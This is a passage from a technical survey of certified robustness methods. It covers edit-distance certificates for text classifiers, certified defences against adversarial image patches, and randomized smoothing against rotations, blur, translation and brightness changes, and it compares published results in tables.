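The simple rule gains 14 to 32%, while the tuned version more than doubles the radius on two data sets but adds little on Yelp. Much of that increase comes from deleting more words overall. In the CERT-ED experiments, a fixed deletion rate of 95% certified a median of 10 edits on both SpamAssassin and LUN, compared with 6 at 90%. A defender should therefore tune the fixed rate first and use that as the baseline.

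Huang and colleagues also report that the certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. This amounts to four or five further edits. Each one multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million, because the attacker can choose both the position and the new word.

### What an edit radius leaves out

Language models can easily paraphrase a 200-word email by changing 100 of its words while keeping its meaning, and no certificate in the tables above comes close to covering that many edits. Moving a 30-word paragraph to the end of a long message can also take 60 edits (30 deletions and 30 insertions), although a reader would barely notice the change. Text-CRS, a 2024 method, certifies some reorderings directly, but according to the CERT-ED paper, the edit-distance radius of Text-CRS is zero for any text longer than two words.

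The certified region can also contain texts whose true label is different. "He likes cats" and "He hates cats" are one substitution apart, so a sentiment classifier that labels the first correctly with a certified radius of 1 must mislabel the second. This matters less for detecting spam or unreliable news, where the evidence is spread over the whole text.

The number of edits also depends on the unit. If the units are words separated by spaces, a misspelling is one edit, but inserting a space inside a word turns one unit into two and counts as two edits. In malware detection, four of six published attacks made far more edits than the certificate covers. Deletion smoothing still had the lowest attack success rate on four of the six, but this is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

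### A dataset as the sequence

The same certificate works for any procedure that takes a list and returns a decision. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) applies it to interpretability research, where a circuit is the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers find circuits by running a discovery algorithm on a set of examples, and swapping a few examples can change the result. Here the set is the sequence and each example is one item. The method deletes each example with probability 0.6, runs the algorithm on 1,000 such subsets, and counts the results as votes on each component. A component is in the circuit if it wins more than 95% of the votes and out if it loses more than 95%. The method leaves out components in between.

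With these settings the radius is ln(0.55)/ln(0.6) = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Larger example sets tolerate heavier deletion and gave radii of up to 59.

On ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and recognized 95% of the images of their own class, whereas ordinary circuits peaked at 83% with 70% of the components. On ImageNet-A, where the full network scores 7%, certified circuits recognized 94% and ordinary circuits 60%. The test uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every image would score 100%. This makes the gains in accuracy harder to interpret than the smaller size and greater stability.

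The vote bound supports a weaker claim than the paper's theorem, which states that a certified component keeps its status after any edit within the radius. A component with 96% of the votes keeps at least 56% after one example is replaced. That is still a majority, but it is less than the 95% needed to certify the component again. A rerun on the edited set could therefore abstain on that component, though it could not certify the opposite decision.

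## Certifying against adversarial patches

A patch attacker may put any content into one connected region, anywhere in the image. The threat model limits the region's size, usually to a square of m by m pixels. LaVAN, an attack from 2018, reduced a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a patch covering 2% of the image.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues cut the accuracy of the leading uncertified defence to 14% and proposed the first certified defence. Their defence used interval bound propagation and certified 30% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, but its accuracy on clean images was only 48%.

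Random ablation already applies to patches, but its certificate is weak. A 5 by 5 patch changes 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If the defender keeps 25 random pixels, 46% of the possible choices include an attacked pixel, so class A needs more than 96% of the votes. If the defender keeps 50, 72% of the choices include one, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the image. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, found that ablation certified 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images against these patches with 25 kept pixels and none with 50 or more.

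The L0 certificate is weak here because it also covers attackers who scatter their 25 pixels over the whole image. Patch pixels are adjacent, so the defender does better by keeping adjacent pixels too. If the 25 kept pixels form one 5 by 5 block, only 81 of the 1,024 possible block positions (8%) touch the patch.

### Voting over bands and blocks

Levine and Feizi's best method keeps a vertical band of the image instead of a block:

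1. Choose a band width s. For each of the w columns in the image, make a copy that keeps the s columns starting there and hides everything else. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
2. Run the base classifier on all w copies.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch of width m touches at most m + s − 1 of the bands. A CIFAR-10 image has width w = 32, which gives 32 votes. With m = 5 and s = 4, a patch in columns 10 to 14 touches the bands that start in columns 7 to 14, so the attacker can change at most 8 votes. Moving 8 votes from A to a rival shrinks A's lead by 16, so A must lead by at least 16 votes, or 17 if the tie rule favours the rival. A vote of 21 to 4, with 7 votes for other classes, is enough in either case.

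There are only 32 copies, so the vote can be counted exactly, as with the one-number version of splitting noise. If the runner-up's count were unknown, A would need more than 24 votes instead of the 21 in this example. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57% of images with the exact vote and 50% with a sampled vote of 10,000 random bands.

Wider bands are easier to classify but touch the patch more often. These are the results for 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10 validation images:

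| Band width | Lead needed, out of 32 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 84% | 58% |
| 8 | 24 | 91% | 53% |
| 11 | 30 | 92% | 45% |

With bands of width 4, the method certified 57.6% of the test images and had a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On MNIST it certified 52%, less than the 60% certified by Chiang and colleagues' defence. On ImageNet, which that defence could not handle, the method certified 13.9% against 42 by 42 patches, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

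The block version keeps an s by s square, and an m by m patch overlaps the block in (m + s − 1)² of its possible positions. A block of width 12 overlaps a 5 by 5 patch in 256 of 1,024 positions, or a quarter, the same fraction as for a band of width 4. The block version certified 56% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than the band version, and took 28 times as long because it has to classify 32 times as many copies of each image.

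The base classifier may also abstain, or vote for several classes at once, without affecting the proof, because each count still changes by at most m + s − 1. On MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, letting the network abstain on them raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53%. Abstention made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

Other early methods voted inside the network. In *PatchGuard* (2020), each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, and the defence masks features that look suspicious. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) takes a majority vote over many small regions and trains the network directly for that vote. Its method certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches with 86% clean accuracy, and processed all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds.

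### Vision transformers as base classifiers

Band smoothing is slow on large images. A 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image has 224 bands, so one prediction takes 224 runs of the network. A convolutional network also does most of its computation on hidden pixels.

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector called a token. In every layer, each token can draw on all the others. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) dropped the tokens whose squares were completely hidden. With 16-pixel squares, a visible band 19 pixels wide leaves 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so accuracy barely changes.

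Transformers also classified the bands more accurately. Salman and colleagues held the band width at 19 pixels and compared networks of similar size on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. A smoothed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, certified 18% of the images, and a small transformer certified 32%. A larger transformer certified 38% and labelled 69% of clean images correctly. Salman and colleagues suggest that a transformer can attend to the whole visible band from the first layer, while a convolutional network has to combine distant pixels over many layers. On CIFAR-10, transformers gained less, up to 5 points.

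The speed-up came from two changes. Dropping tokens let the small transformer process 1,024 images in 14 seconds, compared with 150 seconds for the smoothed ResNet-50. Using only every tenth band then cut the larger transformer's time from 31.5 seconds to 3.2, with 37% certified accuracy. A 32-pixel patch touches about 5 of the 23 remaining bands, roughly the same share as the 50 of 224 it touches when every band is used. An ordinary ResNet-50 needs 0.67 seconds for the same number of images.

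Salman and colleagues also widened the bands to 37 pixels at test time without retraining. Clean accuracy rose to 73%, three points below an ordinary ResNet-50, and certified accuracy stayed at 38%. At this width a patch touches 68 of the 224 bands, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 136 votes. Higher accuracy on the wider bands made up for this stricter requirement.

### Covering the patch with masks

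A defender can also do the opposite and hide a small part of the image, trying enough positions that one of them must cover the patch. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced the leading method of this kind in *PatchCleanser* (2021). It works with any classifier and involves no noise. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, set it out for 5 by 5 patches on 32 by 32 images. A 6 by 6 grid of masks, each 9 by 9 pixels and 5 pixels from the next, covers every possible patch position completely with at least one mask. The classifier then works as follows:

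1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority label and add every possible second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes step 2, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs of masks, 666 checks in total.

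To see why this is enough, suppose the attacker adds a patch, and let M be a mask that covers it. The patched and clean images are identical once M is applied to both, so the label under M is correct and stays correct under any second mask. The labels in step 1 therefore cannot all agree on a wrong class. A mask that gives a wrong label fails step 2, because adding M changes the label to the correct one. If the majority label is wrong, the label under M differs from it and M passes step 2, so the method never reaches step 3 with a wrong majority.

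Two 9 by 9 masks hide at most 16% of the image, while keeping only a band of width 4 hides 87.5%. With the masks, the network therefore classifies nearly complete images and keeps nearly all of its accuracy. But a single wrong label among the 666 checks voids the certificate, whereas a vote over bands tolerates some errors.

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports 62.1% certified accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy for PatchCleanser. The table compares it with other methods on the same task, all of which guarantee the correct label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for VOT, a voting method, and PatchCURE, a faster masking method from 2024. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for MSGreedyCutout, a way of training a network to handle masked images.

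| Method | Approach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi (2020) | Vote over bands | 44% | 14% |
| Smoothed transformer (2021) | Vote over bands | 69% | 38% |
| VOT (2024) | Vote | 71% | 41% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | Masks | 81% | 53% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Masks | 84% | 62% |
| MSGreedyCutout (2023) | Masks | 82% | 65% |

Masking is clearly ahead on this benchmark, in both columns.

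### When the mask hides the evidence

Masking fails when a small part of the image determines the class. For example, the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 differ only in the digits. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a benchmark of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified 4.8% of the test images. With a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% for masks at the border and 50 to 59% for the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed all the checks.

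They then trained the network on images hidden by random pairs of the defence's own masks. Half of the time, one mask in the pair came from the centre of the grid. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0% with the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% with the smaller network. The defended ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof holds for any classifier, so changing the training does not affect the guarantee.

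The gain is over a network that had never been trained on masked images. PatchCleanser's original recipe includes some training with random squares hidden, so it would probably close part of the gap. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. They also report that accuracy under an actual attack rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, but that attack targeted the undefended network, so a stronger one could lower the 85.7%, though not below 60.0%, the certified accuracy on those images.

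### Detecting a patch instead of recovering the label

The methods so far all provide certified recovery, which guarantees that the system returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that every patched version of a certified image either gets the correct label or sets off an alarm. An attacker can still force alarms, so detection is useful only where there is a safe fallback, such as handing control to a person.

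Detection needs only one round of masks. The system raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. The certificate requires all masked copies of the clean image to get the correct label. If a patch causes the unmasked image to get a wrong label, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the correct one, and the disagreement triggers the alarm.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this rule to images that get wrong labels under some masks. Their method, HiCert, also raises an alarm if any masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image but with confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every wrong label among its masked copies has confidence below the same threshold. If an attacker then adds a patch, the copy whose mask covers the patch gets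 either the correct label, which differs from the attacker's label, or a wrong label with low confidence, and either result triggers the alarm.

These are the results on ImageNet with a 2% patch and a threshold of 0.8. Both methods use the same network, which labels 82.5% of clean images correctly:

| | One-mask agreement | HiCert |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (detection) | 69.3% | 82.0% |
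| False alarms on correctly labelled clean images | 16.0% | 48.6% |
| Clean images that are correct, certified and cause no alarm | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy on clean images that cause no alarm | 91.3% | 97.5% |

HiCert certifies nearly every image the network classifies correctly, but it raises an alarm on almost half of them when there is no attack. A detector that always raised an alarm would certify every image and be useless, so a certified detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. HiCert's 82.0% detection rate is also not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is for recovery.

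Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask reaches 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser, with a single round of masks. They place the masks so that each possible patch position is covered by k masks, usually six. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, the method returns the class predicted exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none.

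Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every position k times, but this does not imply that the rule returns the correct label. The six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, but the attacker may influence the labels under the others. Suppose the patch leaves one of those labels correct and changes the rest to one wrong class. The correct class then appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and the wrong class wins as the majority. A certificate has to rule this case out. Certified accuracy against 3% patches was also highest at k = 1, where one vote is enough to make a rival class look correct. The 75.5% is therefore not an established recovery figure. It is close to the figures for detection methods, which also use one round of masks.

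The speed advantage is also doubtful. The paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for six-fold coverage of a 32-pixel patch with 48-pixel masks on a 224-pixel image, more than PatchCleanser's 666 checks.

### Images that may already carry a patch

The figures above are for clean images, which researchers use to test a defence before deployment. A deployed system may receive images that already contain a patch, and its operator may want to know whether a particular answer is reliable.

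Voting methods can certify such images with no extra work. The received image and the clean one differ only within a patch, so if the top label's lead on the received image is large enough, the clean image gets the same label. Zhou and colleagues prove in the MRCert paper that masking methods cannot certify such images. When the true label is unknown, the check compares the prediction on each masked image with the prediction on the unmasked image. If a patch on a certified image has fooled the network, the unmasked prediction is wrong and the mask that covers the patch gives the correct one, so the check always fails.

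MRCert solves this with up to four masks. If any pair of masks changes the image's unmasked label, it looks for a first mask whose label stays the same when any two more are added, and returns that label. It certifies the answer if the label also stays the same when any three more are added. The extra masks cover the case where the received image and the hypothetical attacked one have patches in different places.

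In the table, the "round-trip" columns give the share of clean images for which the method certifies both the image and every patched version of it. All figures are for ImageNet images 224 pixels wide.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Round-trip, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Round-trip, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT (vote) | 71% | 51% | 31% | 41% | 12% |
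| PatchCURE (masks) | 81–82% | 64% | impossible | 53% | impossible |
| MRCert (masks) | 81% | 58% | 39% | 40% | 16% |

MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE because it uses additional masks. In a test that added 16-pixel patches to 500 images, MRCert certified the correct label for 35% of the patched images that had fooled the network, and PatchCURE did so for none.

### Unknown size, shape and number

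Every patch certificate assumes a maximum patch size, but the methods use it at different stages. In band smoothing, the classifier does not depend on the patch size. The defender counts the votes once and then calculates the largest patch that the lead covers. With bands of width 4 on CIFAR-10, a vote of 27 to 4 has a lead of 23, so up to 11 votes can change without changing the prediction, and the certificate covers patches up to 8 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width hardly depends on the patch size, so one trained model works for many sizes. The method cannot certify against patches about half as wide as the image or wider, because they touch more than half of the bands.

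Masking methods require the patch size in advance, because a patch larger than the masks is never fully covered. PatchGuard likewise gives no guarantee for patches above its chosen size. The defender can choose larger masks, but they hide more of the image. PatchCleanser with a transformer certifies only 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering a quarter of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to images with several labels. Its certified average precision, a score for ranking the correct labels highest, also falls with patch size, from fairly high for patches up to 2% of the image to near zero for patches of 32%.

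*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the patch size from the received image. The method starts with a mask at least a quarter the size of the image and shrinks it until it no longer restores a consistent label. It then uses the size of the last mask that worked to compute a standard certificate. The estimate assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image and that any single pixel of the patch can mislead the classifier. An attacker can design a patch that violates the second assumption, which may make the estimate too small, so the method is a heuristic and does not guarantee robustness to patches of unknown size.

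The effect of a patch's shape depends on the defence. A vertical band certificate depends only on the patch's width, so with bands of width 4, a 5 by 5 square is no easier to certify against than a stripe 5 pixels wide and as tall as the image. A strip one pixel high and 25 wide has the same number of pixels as the square, but it touches 28 of the 32 bands, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify against it. Block smoothing treats height and width alike, and a patch of height a and width b touches (a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) blocks. A masking defence needs masks for every shape that the attacker may use. PatchCleanser can cover all rectangles up to 1% of the image, but with lower certified accuracy than for squares alone. An irregular patch is covered if it fits inside a covered rectangle.

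Several patches are much harder to certify against than one. Two separate 5 by 5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands of width 4, so even a unanimous vote ends in a tie. With bands one pixel wide, the required lead would be 20 votes. To handle two patches, PatchCleanser replaces single masks with pairs of masks, and its certificate must check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of masked copies from 666 to 66,711. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 89.2% of images against two 1% patches. Neither VOT nor PatchCURE certified any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

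*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) puts a filter in front of a smoothed transformer and reports 46.3% "robust accuracy" on ImageNet against four 1% patches at once. This is the accuracy under one attack, LaVAN, with the patches in the corners of the image. It gives no lower bound for other attacks or positions, so it is not comparable to certified accuracies.

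## Certifying against rotations, translations and other image transformations

A rotation or a change of lighting alters nearly every pixel, unlike a patch, which leaves most of the image unchanged. But the attacker controls only one or two numbers, such as the angle of rotation.

Even a small rotation can change an image by far more than an Lp certificate covers. If the upper half of a 224 by 224 RGB image is black and the lower half is white, rotating it by one degree about its centre switches about 219 pixels between black and white, an L2 change of about 26. Rotating it by ten degrees gives a change of about 81. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 unanimous votes certifies an L2 radius of only 3.8.

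Ordinary networks are vulnerable to these transformations. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network by trying 100 random rotation angles within 30 degrees and keeping the worst, which cut its accuracy from 88.6% to 21.6%.

### Noise on the parameter

The remedy is to randomize the angle instead of the pixels. Let φ(x, α) be the image x transformed with parameter α. The defender draws many random parameters β and takes the usual vote over the classifier's predictions on the copies φ(x, β).

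The attacker submits φ(x, α), and the defender's random copies of it are φ(φ(x, α), β). Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if one parameter can always do the work of two:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ), where γ depends only on α and β

γ must also be a smooth, one-to-one function of β. In the simplest case, called additive, γ is α + β. Randomly transformed copies of the attacked image are then copies of the clean image with the parameter shifted by α. The defender can treat "transform x, then classify" as a base classifier whose only input is the parameter, so every radius for additive noise carries over. For Gaussian noise, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) proved the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), measured in degrees or pixels of movement, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. The number of pixels in the image no longer matters, because the noise has only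 one or two dimensions.

Li and colleagues report 50.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels with σ = 30 pixels, and 55.4% with σ = 40. They report zero with σ = 20, as the formula predicts, because 100,000 votes can certify at most 3.8 × 20 = 76 pixels.

These translation figures depend on how the software fills the gap that a shift leaves. If it fills the gap with black, shifting back does not restore the lost columns, so the transformation is not additive. The TSS experiments use mirror padding, which the paper describes as additive, but ordinary mirror padding is not. Shifting the row a, b, c, d one place to the right drops d, and no later shift can restore it. Shifts are exactly additive only if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, so the published figures are certificates only if the software shifts images that way. With any padding, a defender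 can also check whole-pixel shifts one by one, and there are about 31,000 of them for shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction.

### Gaussian blur

Blurring an image with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is 3 pixels and then with one whose standard deviation is 4 pixels is the same as blurring it once with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). The variance is therefore an additive parameter. The rule is only approximate for kernels that software samples at whole pixels or cuts off at the image's edge.

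An attacker can add blur but cannot apply a negative amount, so the defender needs noise on one side only. Suppose the defender draws the squared width β from an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λβ). The worst-case argument is then very short:

1. If the attacker adds blur α, the total blur of the copies is α + β, which is never below α.
2. Above α, the density of the total blur is e^(λα) times what it was for the clean image. The likelihood ratio therefore takes only two values, 0 and e^(λα).
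3. The losing share 1 − p_A can grow by at most this factor, so A keeps its majority if e^(λα)(1 − p_A) < 1/2.

Solving for α gives the radius

r = (1/λ) · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) )

which has the same form as the Laplace radius for L1 changes. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.99 it is ln 50 = 3.9, a kernel about 2 pixels wide. The formula agrees with the one that Li and colleagues prove. Their text labels the distribution Exp(1/λ), but their density makes λ the rate, so an implementation that takes λ as the mean would be wrong.

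The table compares three one-sided noises, each with standard deviation 1. The folded Gaussian is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable.

| p_A | Uniform | Folded Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 3.15 | 3.91 |

Exponential noise gives the largest certified radius only when one class receives a large majority of the votes. This is usually the case for blurred images because networks classify them consistently, and exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

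The mean of the noise has to suit the range of blur being certified. To certify squared widths up to 36 on ImageNet, noise with mean 5 requires the top class to get 99.96% of the votes, and it certified no test images. Mean 10 requires 98.6% and certified 51.6% of the images. Mean 20 requires only 92%, but the heavier blur lowered clean accuracy from 59.2% to 53.2%, and certified accuracy was 48.4%.

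All these radii run from a clean image to blurrier ones. A defender who has only the received image needs a guarantee in the opposite direction, where exponential noise gives a much smaller radius. If the received image already has blur α, its votes include no copies with less blur than α. A share 1 − e^(−λα) of the clean image's copies have less blur than α, and in the worst case the base classifier returns another class on all of them. Class A is then only guaranteed a share e^(−λα) · p_A of the clean image's votes, so the radius is ln(2p_A)/λ. For λ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, that is 0.68 instead of 3.9.

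Fischer and colleagues distinguish between distributional and individual guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a certified accuracy, measured on clean test images, that should hold for new images from the same source. An individual guarantee is a certificate for the particular image the classifier receives. When the noise is symmetric and the transformation is additive, the same radius applies to both.

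### Brightness, contrast and combinations

Li and colleagues write a change of brightness and contrast as e^k(x + b), where b shifts every pixel and e^k multiplies the result. Two such changes in a row amount to one, but the parameters do not simply add. If the attacker uses (k₁, b₁) and the defender (k₂, b₂), the result is

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂)

The attack therefore shifts the defender's noise and stretches its brightness part by a factor of e^(−k₁). The paper first bounds A's share under the stretched noise, then applies the Gaussian formula to the shift. Suppose A has 99% of the votes, the contrast and brightness noises both have standard deviation 0.6, and the attacker adds 0.4 to every pixel and then cuts contrast to 60% (k₁ = −0.51). Stretching can lower A's share to 88% at worst, which leaves a Gaussian radius of 1.16. The shift has length √((0.51/0.6)² + (0.4/1.0)²)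 = 0.94, where 1.0 is the stretched standard deviation. This is less than 1.16, so the prediction holds.

The certificate assumes that pixel values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Cameras and image files clip such values, which loses information that a second brightness change cannot restore. The paper suggests treating the clipping thresholds as extra parameters, and notes that a competing method, Semantify-NN, certifies clipped changes.

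Blur, translation, brightness and contrast remain resolvable when the attacker combines them, but each transformation raises the share of votes that class A needs. Suppose the blur noise has mean 5, the translation noise has σ = 20 pixels, and the attacker blurs by a squared width of 10 and shifts the image by 10 pixels. The blur can multiply the share of votes against A by e² = 7.4. The shift is half a standard deviation, so A must still have Φ(0.5) = 69% of the votes after the blur, which requires 95.8% before the attack.

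### Why rotation breaks the rule

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30. The new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so software interpolates their values, usually by taking a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. A second rotation interpolates again. The copies of an attacked image are therefore only approximately rotated copies of the clean one, and the parameter-space theorem does not apply. Scaling has the same problem.

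One can ignore the discrepancy and smooth over angles anyway, which gives a good heuristic defence but no certificate. Fischer and colleagues did this with networks that had no special training, against an attacker who tried 100 angles within 30 degrees. Accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.

A related difficulty arises when the received image has already been rotated. Even if the rotated image x′ keeps its label under every further rotation within 30 degrees, the original x may have a different label, because rotating x′ back does not exactly return x.

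### The TSS solution

For rotation, Li and colleagues leave the angle alone and return to Gaussian noise on the pixels. The range of angles forms a curve through the space of images, and the idea is to cover the curve with L2 balls:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the clean image to each.
2. Run ordinary Gaussian smoothing on each rotated image. All of them must give class A. Let R be the smallest of their L2 radii.
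3. Compute a number M such that every rotation in the range lies within L2 distance M of one of the N rotated images.
4. If M < R, every angle in the range gives class A.

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many angles, so the method takes n closely spaced points between two neighbouring angles and measures the squared L2 distance from each point to the two neighbours. To cover the angles between these points, it uses a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change per degree. The paper derives L from the image. A pixel contributes more to L if it is far from the centre, where it moves faster, and if the colours along its path vary a lot. Over a gap of h degrees, the squared distance can exceed the average of its two end values by at most L·h. Adding this margin makes M a true upper bound on the distance.

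The two levels save a lot of computation. With N = 556 and n = 200, a setting the paper uses on CIFAR-10, the defender rotates the image about 111,000 times but runs the smoothed classifier on only 556 of the rotated images. M does not depend on the network, so the defender can compute it once per image and reuse it.

The noise level determines how fine the grid must be. For rotations on CIFAR-10 the noise was σ = 0.05, and 10,000 unanimous votes then give an R of about 0.16, so neighbouring images must be very close together. On ImageNet the noise was σ = 0.5 and the largest possible R was 1.6. To save time, the program stops sampling at an angle once R provably exceeds M, and gives up on the image at the first angle that fails. It still took 39 minutes per ImageNet image on average. Running 556 tests does not require a stricter error rate for each one. If some angle's true radius is too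 small, the certificate can be issued only if that angle's own test wrongly passes, which happens with probability at most α.

Rotation also moves the corners out of the frame, so the classifier blackens the 21% of a square image that lies outside the largest centred circle. When scaling shrinks the image, a black border moves in and makes pixel values jump. The number of jumps is at most the number of rows plus the number of columns, and the method bounds the distance separately on each side of a jump.

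The general recipe is to add noise to whatever part of the change is resolvable and to sample the rest. For rotation with a brightness shift of up to b₀, the defender adds a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b to the pixel noise. If the attacker may also add an L2 change of size r, the condition becomes

R > √( (M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)² )

Sampling gets expensive as soon as two parameters are not resolvable. A grid of 556 angles by 556 scales has 309,000 points.

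The table gives ImageNet results on 500 test images. The ordinary network labels 74.4% of clean images correctly, and its entry in the last column is its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 73.0% | 46.2% |
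| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20%, ±20% | 32.8% | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Certifying against resolvable changes reduces clean accuracy only slightly in most rows. Certifying against rotation and scaling reduces it a lot, because the classifier has to classify images with added Gaussian pixel noise. Against rotation alone, the ordinary ImageNet network kept 37.0% accuracy under attack and the smoothed one 37.8%, so the defence added a guarantee but almost no practical robustness. The defence helps more when the attacker can also change brightness by 20%. That attack reduced the ordinary network to 21.2% accuracy, while the smoothed one kept 36.8%, with 26.8% certified.

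The method does much better on smaller images. It certified 97.4% of MNIST images for rotations within 50 degrees. On CIFAR-10 it certified 70.6% within 10 degrees and 63.6% within 30, whereas DeepG, a deterministic verifier, certified 62.5% and 10.6%.

Saving the rotated image to a file also rounds every value to a multiple of 1/255. On an ImageNet image, this adds an L2 change of about 0.4, which the defender can include as r in the condition above. The paper tests r = 0.05, which is too small to cover this change. Rounding also affects the blur and brightness certificates, which assume that two changes combine exactly.

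### Keeping the noise on the angle

Fischer and colleagues keep the random angles and add a second layer of smoothing to handle the interpolation error. For each random angle β, the defender rotates the received image by β and classifies the result with an inner Gaussian-smoothed classifier whose L2 radius must be at least E. If the attacker rotated the clean image by γ, interpolation makes this result differ from the clean image rotated once by γ + β. When the L2 distance between the two images is below E, the inner classifier gives the same answer for both, so the votes behave as if rotations were additive. If the distance exceeds E for a share ρ of the random angles, the certified rotation radius falls to σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ρ).

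The nesting takes a lot of compute. On ImageNet, 50 angles with 2,500 noisy copies each took 125,000 network runs and about 100 seconds per image. Using few angles also limits the certified radius. At the paper's error rates and σ = 30°, the radius is at most 37° with 50 unanimous angles and at most 57° with 200.

The guarantee depends on where E comes from, and the paper offers three versions:

- IndivSPT computes E for the received image alone. Each pixel of that image is an average of four unknown original pixels, which limits what the originals can have been. Interval arithmetic turns this into a range for every original pixel, and E covers every image within the ranges and every attack angle. The result is an individual guarantee. On MNIST, for attacks within 10 degrees, it proved for 81% of the attacked images that the label matched the original's.
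- DistSPT with one E for the whole data set estimates E from 1,000 training images, then measures how many images respect it. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the measured share was at least 99%. The guarantee for a new image therefore holds only with about that probability, on top of the usual sampling error.
- DistSPT with a separate E for each test image gives smaller values of E and larger radii, but only a distributional guarantee, because the calculation needs the clean image.

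For small images, both DistSPT versions use interval arithmetic to bound the error over all attack angles. This was too slow for ImageNet, so the paper used the worst of 10 random attack angles instead. Its ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Even against this weaker attacker, certified accuracy within 30 degrees was 16% with a separate E for each image, compared with 30.4% for TSS against every angle. With a single E for all images, a smaller value raises certified accuracy but weakens the guarantee. At E = 0.95, certified accuracy was 12%, but the error stayed within E for only 75% of images. At E = 1.35, certified accuracy was 6%, and the error stayed within E for 99% of images.

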